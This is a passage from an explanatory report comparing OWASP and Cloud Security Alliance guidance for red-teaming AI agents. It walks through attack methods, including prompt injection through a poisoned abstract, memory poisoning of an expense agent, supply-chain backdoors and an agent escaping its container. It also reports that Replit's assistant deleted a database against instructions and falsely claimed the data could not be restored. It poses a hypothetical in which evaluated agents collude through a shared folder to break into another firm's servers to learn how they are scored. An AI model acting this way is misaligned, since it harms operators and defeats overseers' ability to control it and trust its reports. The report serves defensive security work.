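| 2. Implementation evaluation | The way developers have built the model into an application | Does the filter on incoming papers catch the instruction? |
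| 3. System evaluation | The infrastructure and the connections between parts | Can someone reach the notes database without going through the agent? |
| 4. Runtime, human and agentic evaluation | Behaviour in use, including people and other agents | Does the owner trust a false alert and act on it? |

Each phase has a checklist of about two pages. Testing in phases helps locate a fault. For example, if the agent emails its notes to a stranger, the filter let a bad instruction through, the model followed it, and the email tool accepted the address. Testing only the finished system would reveal the leak but might not show which of these failures was easiest to fix.

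OWASP (2025) covers scope, risks, threat modelling and strategy before its phases and checklists, whereas the CSA guide leaves threat modelling to other documents. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* explains that the OWASP guide draws on a NIST profile for generative AI. The team sorts its planned tests by stage of development, scope of the risk (the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem) and source of the risk.

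The guide also asks the team to consider risks from three perspectives, which Resilient Cyber lists as security for the operator, and safety and trust for users. The same research agent can fail on all three. A leak of stored notes harms the company that runs the agent. A false alert about a medicine could harm a reader who acts on it. Many false alerts, even harmless ones, lead people to stop reading the real ones. A team of only penetration testers would probably concentrate on the leak, which may be why the guide has a section on the team's composition and expertise.

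That section belongs to a chapter on mature red teaming, which also covers how the work fits into the organisation and how the team reports. Another section covers using the results of model evaluation. For instance, if the model obeys instructions in footnotes more often than those in the main text, testers can put later attacks in footnotes.

OWASP's guide gives agents little space. The section on risks from multi-agent systems takes up about a page, and the checklist for the fourth phase, which covers both agents and human behaviour, takes up about two, while the CSA guide has 43 pages of tests for agents. The difference is understandable, since OWASP's guide came out in January 2025, a month before the first version of *Threats and Mitigations*. Testers can use OWASP's guide to organise a test programme for agents, but it doesn't supply most of the tests.

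### Where one guide hands over to the other

The CSA guide refers readers to the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* for the first phase, testing a model in isolation. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, in turn, lists dangers such as goal hijacking, persistent memory poisoning and abuse of delegation between agents, then refers readers to the CSA guide for agents. The AI Exchange helped to produce the CSA guide, so its recommendation isn't independent.

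In the first phase, the tester might send the poisoned abstract straight to the model in forty different wordings and count how often the model proposes to send an email. No email can be sent, because the model has no tools. The tester would then move to the CSA guide, put the successful wordings into a test copy of a research database and run the complete agent. The tester could then examine the outbox, the permissions and the logs, and check whether anyone received a warning.

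The first step saves effort in the second because the tester already has wordings that work, but it can't replace the second. A tool may block the email that the model proposes, and a model that resisted forty wordings in isolation may follow the instruction when it comes from the model's own memory. The CSA's study of PyRIT, in which GPT-4 answered prompts about imaginary roles, belongs almost entirely to the first step.

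OWASP's second and third phases overlap more with the CSA guide, because both documents cover the application around the model and the infrastructure under it. A team that runs all four OWASP phases and then all twelve CSA categories will repeat some work. It would save effort by using OWASP's guide to plan, test the model and assess effects on people, and the CSA guide to test the agent's permissions, memory, tools and messages.

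The Cloud Security Alliance's download page includes "isolated model behaviors" among the things that security teams need to test and presents the guide as the way to test them, but the guide itself excludes such tests. Someone who read only the download page could easily skip the OWASP guide and never test the model on its own.

### The 2026 manual

OWASP has since produced a more practical document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, announced on 1 July 2026 that version 1.0 was open for public comment. The web page of the OWASP group behind both documents, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists the manual first and still offers the 2025 guide.

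The manual's eight phases follow the order of an attack more closely than the guide's four do. They would apply to the research agent as follows.

1. **Planning and scoping.** The team sets objectives, assembles the right skills and agrees on what testers may touch. A test copy of a research database would be in scope, and the public one would not.
2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers gather information about the target. They might work out which family of models the agent uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
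3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone can reach or influence the agent, then match known threats to the points on the map.
4. **Exploitation.** They attack, for example with the poisoned abstract.
5. **Persistence and escalation.** They check whether the attack outlasts the session by corrupting the agent's memory or tools, and whether they can push the agent into restricted actions.
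6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** They establish what data leaked, how far the damage spread and how severe it was on a consistent scale.
7. **Evaluation and reporting.** They score the results so that others can reproduce them, and report to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** Each successful attack becomes a test that runs automatically whenever developers change the agent, and a rule for the people who monitor it.

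The fifth phase matters most for agents. A successful attack on an ordinary chatbot without memory doesn't affect later conversations. But the research agent might act on a planted note every week, so a tester who stopped after the first harmful reply would underestimate the damage.

The seventh phase includes some measurements that the CSA guide lacks. NeuralTrust names four of them. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags as attacks. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

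The first and last of these differ greatly. If an attack worked in seven of forty runs, its success rate was 17.5%. An attacker who can upload ten papers gets ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.175)¹⁰, or about 85%. An executive who sees only the 17.5% might think the agent fairly safe. The 85% also depends on the 17.5% estimate, which could be well off because it comes from only forty runs.

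NeuralTrust's account mentions no acceptable value for any of these measures and no minimum number of runs. Without these, two teams could report results in the same form and still disagree on whether an agent had passed. The account is also a company announcement that promotes NeuralTrust's own Echo Chamber technique, which appears in the manual's appendix and leads a model to refer back to its earlier replies until its safety filters weaken. Independent reports from teams that have used the manual would be better evidence of its quality.

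The manual is still a better starting point for testing agents than the 2025 guide, because it deals directly with memory and tools and follows each finding through to a fix. The 2025 guide remains useful to managers for its advice on scope and staffing. The CSA guide has more detailed tests in some areas, such as permissions that should expire after one job.

### Choosing a provider

Many companies will hire someone else to do the testing. For them, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, which covers both consultants and automated products. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, from February 2026, says it is for buyers who have to decide under pressure, such as security chiefs. Many of them, according to the article, can't tell whether a provider tests how a system really behaves or only runs a packaged set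 of jailbreak prompts. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.)

The criteria treat simple systems, such as chatbots, separately from advanced ones: agents that call tools, systems built on MCP, and groups of agents that work together. They list good and bad signs in a provider's threat models, methods, tools and governance.

A buyer could apply the distinction by asking what evidence each provider will collect about the research agent. One provider might offer to send the model a thousand jailbreaks and report how many it refused. Another might ask for a test copy with a working email tool and access to the logs of tool calls. Only the second provider could find out whether the agent sent the notes outside the company. The first provider's test would cost less and produce a larger number for the report, which is presumably partly why buyers find it hard to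 choose.

Testers can use the criteria to explain to a client why a proper test of an agent takes longer than a test of a chatbot, though the criteria don't contain attacks to run. OWASP's *Red Teaming* page also has a survey of commercial and other tools for the second quarter of 2026. A buyer could find candidates in the survey and use the criteria to reject some of them.

### FinBot and other companions

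OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes a practice target. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system and collect a "flag" as proof of each success. FinBot simulates a financial services application, and OWASP calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after its well-known insecure web shop for training testers. The early challenges concentrated on goal manipulation, and more were to follow.

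FinBot already existed in 2025, but OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) announced the live platform on 28 April 2026, after demonstrations at the RSAC security conference. Its range seems to have widened by then. FinBot reproduces goal hijacking, tool-chain misuse and memory poisoning, according to Sessionize's summary of a conference talk, *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action*. Modalavalasa, an OWASP contributor and chief architect at the security company Straiker, adds broken authorisation and weak runtime controls in *OWASP FinBot CTF*, the summary of another session.

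The first talk also covers what each attack looks like in the agent's traces, the step-by-step records of what it did. Reading traces is the skill that a tester who is used to chatbots is most likely to lack. A hijacked agent can return an ordinary-looking answer while its traces show an extra tool call, so a tester who reads only the answer would record a pass. In FinBot, testers can practise on traces they know contain an attack.

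FinBot can't provide any evidence about a company's own agent. Its designers planted its weaknesses for players to find, unlike the weaknesses in a real agent, which nobody planned. A tester who collects every flag has learned to recognise certain attacks, but would still need the CSA guide or the new manual to decide where to look in a real agent.

Two other OWASP documents are less directly about red teaming agents. HackerNoob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* describes a method for testing any kind of AI. The method covers trustworthiness as well as security, and developers can build it into their existing automated checks. It may suit a company that has a few agents among many other AI systems. OWASP's guide to developing MCP servers securely is for builders, and it fills part of the gap left by the first version of the securing guide, which doesn't include T16.

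## Which threats each list names and which it leaves out

The CSA guide has twelve categories of tests, and version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* lists seventeen threats. OWASP released a third list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, together with version 1.1. It is the shortest of the three, and a busy team will probably use it first, so its omissions matter most.

### The Agentic Top 10

OWASP numbers the entries ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative. The last column gives the incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named when they launched the list.

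| Number | Risk | What goes wrong | Named incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Text that the agent reads changes what it is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with tools it has permission to use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains authority from borrowed or inherited credentials | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, prompt, model or outside agent | GitHub MCP exploit |
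| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false material in the agent's memory, documents or current context | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through a chain of linked agents | None |
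| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A misaligned or compromised agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that "these are not theoretical risks", but they named no incident for four of the ten risks. In slides from January 2026, Sotiropoulos illustrates those four with scenarios instead. In the ASI07 scenario, an attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description, and other agents start sending it instructions. Among the named cases, Replit's agent deleted a real database, but the AutoGPT case was probably a researchers' demonstration, since Sotiropoulos credits it to Positive Security in the slides.

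Sotiropoulos says the method combines real incidents with expert views. OWASP held a public consultation that included NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan. It also had an expert review board evaluate the list (OWASP, 2025). OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page names eleven people on that board, eight of them from companies. Two of the eight, Scott Clinton and Steve Wilson, co-chair the GenAI Security Project's own board, so the review wasn't entirely external. The launch material doesn't include votes or incident counts that would explain the order of the entries.

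Huang, the CSA guide's lead author, contributed to this list too. In OWASP's press release, he says he is "honored" to have done so.

OWASP's names for some entries changed over time, so the numbers are safer to cite. The first risk is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the same press release, and ASI06 is "Memory & Context Injection" on one of Sotiropoulos's slides.

### The three lists side by side

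Sotiropoulos says the goals of the Top 10 include mapping it to the T-numbers, the Top 10 for language models and AIVSS, the severity scoring project. An appendix to the AIVSS document maps that project's own risks to the Top 10. OWASP gave two of those risks the same names as CSA categories, "Agent Untraceability" and "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", so readers can use AIVSS to match some CSA categories to ASI numbers. Another published mapping links the Top 10 to AIUC-1, a separate standard.

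The matches in the table below are judgements based on the definitions in the three lists. The table isn't one of those published mappings, and OWASP's own mapping may differ in places. "Full" means the main danger is the same, even if one entry is broader. "Partial" means the entries share only some of the danger.

| CSA category | *Threats and Mitigations* | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization and control hijacking | T3 full; T9 and T16 partial | ASI03 full |
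| 2. Checker out of the loop | T10 partial | ASI09 partial |
| 3. Critical system interaction | T2 partial | ASI02 partial |
| 4. Goal and instruction manipulation | T6 full | ASI01 full |
| 5. Hallucination exploitation | T5 full | ASI08 partial |
| 6. Impact chain and blast radius | T5 and T13 partial | ASI08 full |
| 7. Knowledge base poisoning | T1 partial | ASI06 partial |
| 8. Memory and context manipulation | T1 full | ASI06 full |
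| 9. Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | T12, T13 and T14 full; T9 and T16 partial | ASI07 full; ASI10 partial |
| 10. Resource and service exhaustion | T4 full | Missing |
| 11. Supply chain and dependency attacks | T17 full; T16 partial | ASI04 full |
| 12. Untraceability | T8 full | Missing |
| No heading; partly in 1, 3 and 4 | T2 Tool misuse | ASI02 full |
| Missing | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | ASI10 full |
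| No heading; partly in 1 | T11 Code attacks | ASI05 full |
| Missing | T15 Human manipulation | ASI09 full |

Eight of the twelve CSA categories have a full match among OWASP's T-numbered threats, and six have one in its Top 10. This overlap is to be expected, because the lists share an earlier source and contributors.

Category 7 is only a partial match because OWASP divides the subject differently. Huang groups poisoned training data, outside sources and stored knowledge. In *Threats and Mitigations*, OWASP leaves most attacks on searchable document stores to its Top 10 for language models and uses T1 for memory. ASI06 includes document stores again, but its definition doesn't mention training data. T1 alone is therefore not enough for a team whose agent relies on a company library.

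None of the ten definitions in the Top 10 covers an attacker running up an agent's costs or an action that nobody can trace. Both subjects appear only as advice, with Sotiropoulos recommending rate limits and telling teams to log everything, including where information came from. A list of ten has no room for a separate entry on each of seventeen threats, and OWASP may have considered poor logging a missing control instead of a risk in itself. But a company that uses the Top 10 as its checklist could test every entry without finding out whether it can reconstruct what its agent did.

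### Headings that only the CSA guide has

OWASP has no separate threat for machinery, connected devices and infrastructure. The nearest is tool misuse (T2), which OWASP says is riskier when an agent controls sensitive operations in critical systems. Sotiropoulos also seems to group physical agents with tool misuse. Right after covering it, his slides show a humanoid robot that another software agent could control.

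In OWASP's terms a robot is a tool, so this placement is reasonable. But the controls for T2 mostly concern permissions, limits and logs, and a machine can hurt someone even when every command is legitimate. Suppose an agent directs a warehouse robot and its "stop" command arrives two seconds late. Huang has testers measure delays between components and check the failsafes, which might reveal the problem. A team using only the OWASP lists would have to think of this risk on its own.

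In May 2025, the other heading that only the CSA guide had was blast radius, meaning how far damage spreads from one compromised agent. *Threats and Mitigations* covers some specific things that spread, such as false outputs and infectious backdoors, but not spread in general. OWASP later added most of what was missing with ASI08. In the example on Sotiropoulos's slide, a monitoring agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and the defence agents that trust it shut down parts of the network. The slide's explanation of the cause is less helpful, because it repeats the text about memory from the ASI06 slide.

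ASI08 and category 6 would still lead a team to do different things. A designer reading ASI08 might require a second check before the defence agents disconnect anything. A tester working through category 6 would take over the monitoring agent, send the false alert and record which systems went down. If the second check came from an agent that relied on the same monitoring data, probably only the test would reveal that weakness.

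### Headings that only OWASP has

None of the CSA guide's twelve categories covers an agent that does harm of its own accord, which OWASP lists as T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviors). Huang does warn in his overview, under "emergent behavior", that an agent might reach its goal in a way its developers didn't anticipate. Perhaps he doesn't make this a category because he defines red teaming as simulating attacks by an adversary, and T7 may not involve one.

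A tester can still provoke the behaviour. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T7, an agent gets hold of confidential merger plans and illegally trades shares based on them. To test for this, someone could give a trading agent a demanding profit target, leave a fake merger memo among its files and see what it buys. The tester shouldn't tell the agent to make illegal trades, because that would test whether it obeys bad instructions, which is a different weakness.

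Huang's guide for the Cloud Security Alliance has no heading for code execution, and that omission matters more now than it did in May 2025. Its category 1 covers part of the danger by having testers send malicious commands to an agent, but OWASP's T11 and ASI05 also cover an agent that writes the harmful code itself. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which an AutoGPT agent visited a web page during a routine task, followed an instruction there to run a script, and ended up giving the attacker control of the machine outside its container.

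Coding agents, which routinely do this kind of work, make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The article also counts 57 published security advisories for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. These counts show where researchers are finding flaws, but they are a poor ranking of danger, since a popular project with a diligent security team will publish more advisories than a neglected one. Someone testing a coding agent with the CSA guide would have to assemble a code execution test from several categories.

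The third gap concerns the people who use an agent. OWASP's T15 covers an attacker who uses an agent to manipulate a user who trusts it. Huang mentions social engineering, the manipulation of people into unsafe actions, but as a skill testers may need to persuade an agent to bypass its guardrails. A red team could follow all twelve CSA categories without checking whether an employee would believe a false payment instruction from the company's own assistant.

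Testing this properly requires deceiving human subjects, which a technical team may have neither the permission nor the training to do. That could explain the omission, although the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* includes human behaviour in its fourth phase.

### Supply chains, seven months apart

The CSA guide has had a supply chain category since May 2025, while OWASP added supply chain threats to its T-numbered list in December. Until then, OWASP relied on the supply chain entry in its Top 10 for language models. Teams that used only T1 to T15 would not have been prompted to check their suppliers.

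Later incidents support giving the subject its own heading. In March 2026, according to Help Net Security, attackers put backdoored versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM connects many agent frameworks to language models. It had nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours before the backdoor was removed. In another case, the publisher of the MCP package postmark-mcp released fifteen harmless versions, then added one line that secretly sent data out.

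Both cases would have been hard to catch with a single test. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker had stolen the credential for publishing the package, so a check that it came from the genuine account would have passed. Postmark-mcp had fifteen clean updates before the bad one, so even a careful inspection of an early version would have found nothing. A tester can check whether a company currently notices a tampered component, as in category 11. To catch a bad update that follows clean ones, the company needs the continuous monitoring that OWASP recommends under T17, or at least a rule against installing new versions as soon as they appear.

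ASI04 differs slightly from both in its emphasis on components that an agent loads while running, such as a tool it finds on an outside server. Traditional supply chain checks happen before release, when nobody knows which tools the agent will pick up. A team that lets its agent discover new tools should probably read ASI04 alongside T17.

### The checker who never hears and the checker who hears too much

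"Checker out of the loop" and T10, "overwhelming human in the loop", sound like two names for one threat. They are closer to opposites.

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and a supervisor has to approve any refund above £500. Huang would have a tester trigger an £800 refund while the usual alert channel is down. The tester checks whether the alert reaches the supervisor another way, how long it takes, and whether it contains enough detail for a decision. Another test checks whether the system passes the request to someone else when the supervisor is slow to answer. Huang also allows the checker to be software. His tests cover ordinary failures as well as attacks.

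For T10, OWASP assumes an attacker who exploits the supervisor's limits. The attacker might submit four hundred requests for £510 in one afternoon and hide a fraudulent one for £5,000 among them. Every alert arrives promptly and in full, but by the third hour the supervisor is approving requests in batches and may miss the fraudulent one.

This system could pass all the tests in Huang's category and still pay the fraudster. One of his steps involves a flood of anomalies, but the tester measures whether the software detects them, not what the person does next. The test with a slow supervisor wouldn't help either. An overwhelmed supervisor may take long enough to trigger the escalation, but one who answers without reading would respond too quickly to trigger it.

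Fixing one problem can make the other worse. If a test shows that the supervisor missed several doubtful refunds, the obvious response is to lower the limit to £200, but that produces many more alerts. OWASP's remedy for overload is to automate low-risk decisions and reserve people for unusual ones. This depends on how the system rates risk. An attacker who works out that refunds under £500 count as low-risk can repeatedly ask for £499, and the supervisor again won't review the requests. Huang partly anticipates this by having testers try values close to a threshold, where an agent should act cautiously.

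A better test would cover both. The tester could hide ten fraudulent requests among fifty ordinary ones, then two hundred, then four hundred, and count how many of the ten the supervisor approves each time. The result would suggest how many alerts a day one person can handle, a figure neither organisation provides.

Two of OWASP's scenarios for T10 don't depend on volume. In one, an attacker tampers with the reviewers' screen to hide important information, which is close to Huang's concern. In the other, the attacker introduces small inconsistencies until people stop trusting the system's requests at all.

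ASI09 describes another failure, in which the reviewer has enough time and information, but the information is false. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant says a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the company's policy requirements. But a poisoned memory influenced that verification, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The employee needed a way to check the payment without relying on the assistant, which faster or fewer alerts wouldn't have provided.

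### Real incidents behind the entries

In 2026, OWASP revisited the evidence in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a report for developers, security professionals and decision-makers on agent threats, governance models and regulation. The previous edition mostly described plausible threats. According to Help Net Security, the new one cites published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category of risk. This is considerably better than the launch material, in which four entries had no named case.

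OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten entries, so the Top 10 looks more like one frequent method of attack and several kinds of damage than ten separate dangers. Overlap between entries therefore inflates a count of findings under the Top 10, as it does under the CSA categories or the T-numbers.

Help Net Security describes two rules of thumb that apply across the entries. Simon Willison, a researcher, warns of a "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, one planted instruction is enough to steal data. Meta's rule, based on this warning, lets an agent have two of the three without human approval but requires a person to be involved if it has all three. The research agent from the first section has private notes, reads strangers' abstracts and sends email, so it would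 need someone to approve its actions. That is a sensible safeguard at a few alerts a week, but hundreds a day would overwhelm the team, which is the threat OWASP lists as T10.

A list of approved commands can also make an attack easier. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor let attackers tamper with the agent's environment so that approved commands did something harmful, and Cursor ran those commands without asking the user. The flaw fits best under ASI05, though one could argue for ASI02 because the agent was using permitted commands.

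OWASP classifies some incidents inconsistently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as the example of tool misuse in their launch post, while *Threats and Mitigations*, published the same month, uses it to illustrate supply chain compromise. Both descriptions fit, since the planted instruction arrived through the supply chain and would have done its damage through the agent's tools. But anyone who counts incidents to decide which entry to fund most could get a different answer from each document.

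The Replit database deletion moved further between categories. *Threats and Mitigations* lists it under supply chains, while the Top 10 uses it as the example of a rogue agent. The Top 10's category fits better, since no attacker was involved. According to Help Net Security, the coding assistant deleted the data despite explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the original.

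OWASP concludes from the Replit incident, in which an AI assistant deleted a database by mistake, that companies whose agents act on live data can no longer keep AI safety and AI security in separate teams. The permissions that allowed the mistake would also have allowed an attacker to make the assistant delete the database. This argument is convincing for containment, because removing the assistant's permission to delete would have stopped both the accident and such an attack. It is less convincing for prevention, because a filter for malicious instructions does not stop an agent from deleting data by mistake.

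### Harm that no outside attacker directed

The Top 10 has the clearest place for such cases, ASI10, though OWASP took some effort to define it. One summary slide by Sotiropoulos limits ASI10 to "compromised or malicious" agents, while a later slide in the same set includes misaligned ones. The definition in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also covers both compromised and misaligned agents. ASI10 thus combines two threats that *Threats and Mitigations* lists separately: T7, an agent that goes wrong by itself, and T13, a malicious or compromised agent among other agents.

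Replit's case involved a single agent, and a hypothetical case with many agents is a harder test of that division. Suppose a company is evaluating the hacking abilities of fifty agents, each of which is supposed to stay in its own closed test network. Some of them find a shared folder that nobody meant them to have and use it to swap notes. They then work together to break into another firm's servers, where they expect to learn how the evaluation is scored.

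T7 fits this well, because the agents do something harmful in pursuit of a goal that no outsider gave them. T6 and ASI01 don't fit, because both require someone to have changed the agents' goals. T13 fits only in part. The agents escape normal monitoring, as its definition requires, but no attacker created or controls them.

The shared folder is harder to match to a listed threat. T12 and ASI07 both concern communication between agents, but they cover attackers who forge or alter messages. Here the messages are genuine, and the danger is that the agents can send them at all. Encrypting and signing them would only give the agents a more secure channel. The best match is ASI10, because Sotiropoulos includes collusion in his definition of it.

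The CSA guide has no heading for the cause of the agents' misbehavior, but it has several for the consequences. Category 1 includes agents that exceed their permissions. Category 9 has a test for collusion, although the agents in that test exchange false results instead of planning an attack. Category 6 covers how far the damage spreads. Category 2 may be the most relevant because it tests whether the people in charge hear about a breach in time. If the evaluators learn of the break-in only when the other firm complains, the agents may have had days to continue. The test could reveal that weakness without anyone having to predict why the agents would misbehave.

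Organising tests around what fails instead of who caused it has an advantage. A tester who takes over an agent and tries to leave its permitted network learns whether the barrier holds, and that result is useful whatever later tries to cross it. The weakness is that the tester stops trying at some point, and fifty agents working together may find a route that a small red team doesn't.

For T7, OWASP recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks, enforcing policy restrictions, requiring human confirmation of risky actions and monitoring. The Top 10 adds a principle that Aikido, a security company, summarises as "least agency", meaning that an agent should have no more autonomy than it needs for safe, limited tasks. This is hard to apply to a cyber evaluation, which tests what agents can do when they are free to act. Evaluators can still limit where the agents act, and would be wise to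 test those limits before the evaluation starts.

None of the three lists would be much help to the firm that the agents broke into. They are for organisations that build, run or test agents, but this firm was attacked by someone else's. Its defenders need ordinary intrusion detection.

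## One expense-claims agent taken through each guide

One of the example threat models in OWASP's *Threats and Mitigations* covers an agent that handles employees' expense claims. The agent extracts information from claims, processes the attached documents and routes the claims through the company's finance workflow. *Case Studies* lists a similar agent among the systems in the multi-agent guide. Neither source specifies an approval limit or how the agent's memory works, so those details are hypothetical here, as are the later test results.

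The agent can read claim forms and receipts, search the company's expense policy, look up past decisions and order payments to employees. It can't change anyone's bank details. It may pay claims of up to £100 by itself. Larger claims, and any claim the agent flags as odd, go to a reviewer in the finance department. The agent stores every decision, including the reviewer's, and retrieves the five most similar ones as precedents when a new claim arrives.

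The fraud comes from OWASP's example of memory poisoning (T1), in which an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent accepts them as normal. Here, an employee invents a £48 taxi journey and claims for it every week, changing the date and amount slightly. The agent pays the first claim and flags the next few as possible duplicates. The reviewer sees the flagged claims one at a time, each with an ordinary-looking taxi receipt, and approves them. The agent stores each approval. After a few weeks, all five precedents are approvals, so the agent stops flagging the claims and pays them without review.

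None of these claims contains an instruction to the agent, so a filter for prompt injection would find nothing.

### The threat entry

The team answers "yes" to the first five of OWASP's six questions and "no" to the sixth, because there is only one agent. These answers give it fourteen threats to consider. OWASP's own model of the expense agent has only nine. Two of those (T12 and T13) involve other agents, such as a compromised HR agent that grants false pay rises, so OWASP evidently had a larger system in mind than its description suggests.

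OWASP also leaves out seven of the fourteen, including T5, cascading hallucinations. This is surprising because *Case Studies* describes a chain that starts with a hallucination as the most dangerous pattern for this agent. The model invents an expense rule, the document search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. A team that copied OWASP's finished example without answering the questions would miss the start of that chain.

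OWASP's examples give a risk and a sample attack for each threat. The entry below adds the attacker's starting point and an assumption to check, because the later stages depend on both.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | T1, memory poisoning |
| Risk | False claims become precedents, and the agent pays later ones without review |
| Example | An employee submits weekly variations of one false taxi receipt |
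| Attacker's access | An ordinary employee account |
| Assumption to check | The agent treats a reviewer's approval as a precedent |

A developer and a security engineer could write this entry in an afternoon, before anyone writes any code. They need the design documents and some knowledge of how the agent will use its memory, but no experience of attacking systems. Someone from finance would help, since finance staff know how people cheat on expenses. The team then hands the entry to whoever is responsible for the architecture.

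### The layer assignment

The MAESTRO playbook starts with a record of the system. In *Templates*, the record includes the type of users and one of three levels of autonomy: a person approves each action, a person can intervene, or the agent acts without oversight. The expense agent doesn't fit into one level, because a person approves every large claim but nobody looks at a small claim unless the agent flags it. The taxi claims are all small, so the team should record the highest level of autonomy.

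The same page includes a warning that systems open to outsiders have more possible attackers. This is true, but it could falsely reassure the team, because the attacker here is an employee.

The team then lists the components and assigns each a primary layer, as *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* recommends. That page puts document stores and searchable databases in layer 2, and Elevate puts human oversight in layer 7.

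| Component | Layer | Its part in the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads and judges claims | 1 | Treats earlier approvals as a reason to approve |
| Store of past decisions | 2 | Holds the misleading approvals |
| Code that retrieves precedents and orders payments | 3 | Gives the model only the five closest matches |
| Payment logs | 5 | Show a series of small, ordinary payments |
| £100 limit | 6 | Never applies, because every claim is below it |
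| Finance reviewer | 7 | Approves the flagged claims one at a time |

The threat belongs mainly in layer 2, but the route to it starts in layer 7, with the reviewer. Restricting who can write to the decision store wouldn't help, because the misleading entries come from a reviewer who is supposed to write to it. Someone who knew the threat only as "memory poisoning" might try that restriction anyway.

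*Case Studies* adds two threats that make the fraud easier. One is model inconsistency, in which the agent approves a receipt one time and flags the same receipt another time. A single approval helps a fraudster because the agent stores it as a precedent. The other is an attack on the document search, in which an employee words a claim to resemble claims the policy allows.

A security architect would probably lead this work, with help from the people who run the servers and the finance system, because no single developer is likely to know all seven layers. The work starts in the design phase, but according to IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*, it is not a one-time exercise. If the company later lets the agent change bank details, for example, the team has to look for new routes. The architect gives the developers the layer table and the route from the reviewer to the payment.

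### The control

In the *Securing Agentic Applications Guide*, the store of past decisions belongs to KC4, the memory component, and the guide advises validating what the agent writes there. (OWASP lists a second version of the guide dated November 2026, so this advice may change soon.) Playbook 2 in *Threats and Mitigations* lists more memory controls, but several would do little against the taxi claims.

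| Control in Playbook 2 | Effect on the fraud |
|---|---|
| Scan new entries for anomalies | Each entry looks normal unless the scanner compares it with earlier ones |
| Accept entries only from trusted sources | The source is the finance reviewer |
| Validate stored data cryptographically | This proves that nobody altered the approvals, and nobody did |
| Flag unusually frequent changes to memory | One extra claim a week is not unusual |
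| Require outside validation before a lasting change | This works if the validator can see the earlier claims |
| Restore an earlier state of the memory | This removes the false precedents, along with every genuine decision since |

Some of OWASP's more useful suggestions are in other playbooks. In Playbooks 1 and 5, OWASP recommends flagging agent outputs that were first denied and later suspiciously approved. Playbook 6 includes checking whether an agent decides similar cases consistently, but it is for systems with several agents, and this team answered "no" to the question that leads there.

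The developers could combine these ideas into a control with three rules.

1. Before the agent pays a claim, ordinary code compares it with the same employee's claims from the past 90 days. If the merchant is the same and the amounts are within 10% of each other, the code holds the payment for review.
2. The reviewer sees the new claim next to all the claims it resembles.
3. The agent can't use a held claim as a precedent, even if the reviewer approves it.

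The first rule is in code because, as *Case Studies* points out, a preventive control shouldn't depend on the language model's compliance. The second rule departs slightly from OWASP's advice to give reviewers short explanations written by AI. An agent with a poisoned memory might truthfully write that the claim is consistent with five approved claims, which would encourage the reviewer to approve it too.

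This control will also hold a claim every week from an honest employee who takes the same taxi home after each Thursday shift. If a hundred employees do this, the reviewer gets a hundred extra claims a week and may start approving them unread (T10). Automating low-risk approvals, as OWASP suggests, would let the fraud through, because most companies would consider a £48 taxi fare low-risk. The team has to choose for itself between more reviewing and more undetected fraud.

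Developers build this control before launch. They need access to the source code, the decision store and the connection to the payments system. The work requires ordinary programming skills more than knowledge of AI. They give the testers the working control and its settings. With the settings, a tester can also try claims just outside the limits, such as one for £42 after one for £48.

### The test

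The CSA guide has no test for duplicate expense claims, so the tester has to assemble one. The closest sub-test is 4.8.3, on memory poisoning. In sub-test 4.8.4, the tester spreads an attack over time to see whether the agent connects the steps. Sub-test 4.7.4, on agents that learn as they work, includes checking that they learn only from approved feedback. The reviewer's approvals are feedback of this kind.

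In Huang's section 4.8.3, the tester inserts misleading material into the agent's memory. This quickly shows whether bad precedents change the agent's decisions, but not whether an employee could put them there. Submitting claims through an ordinary account tests both.

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
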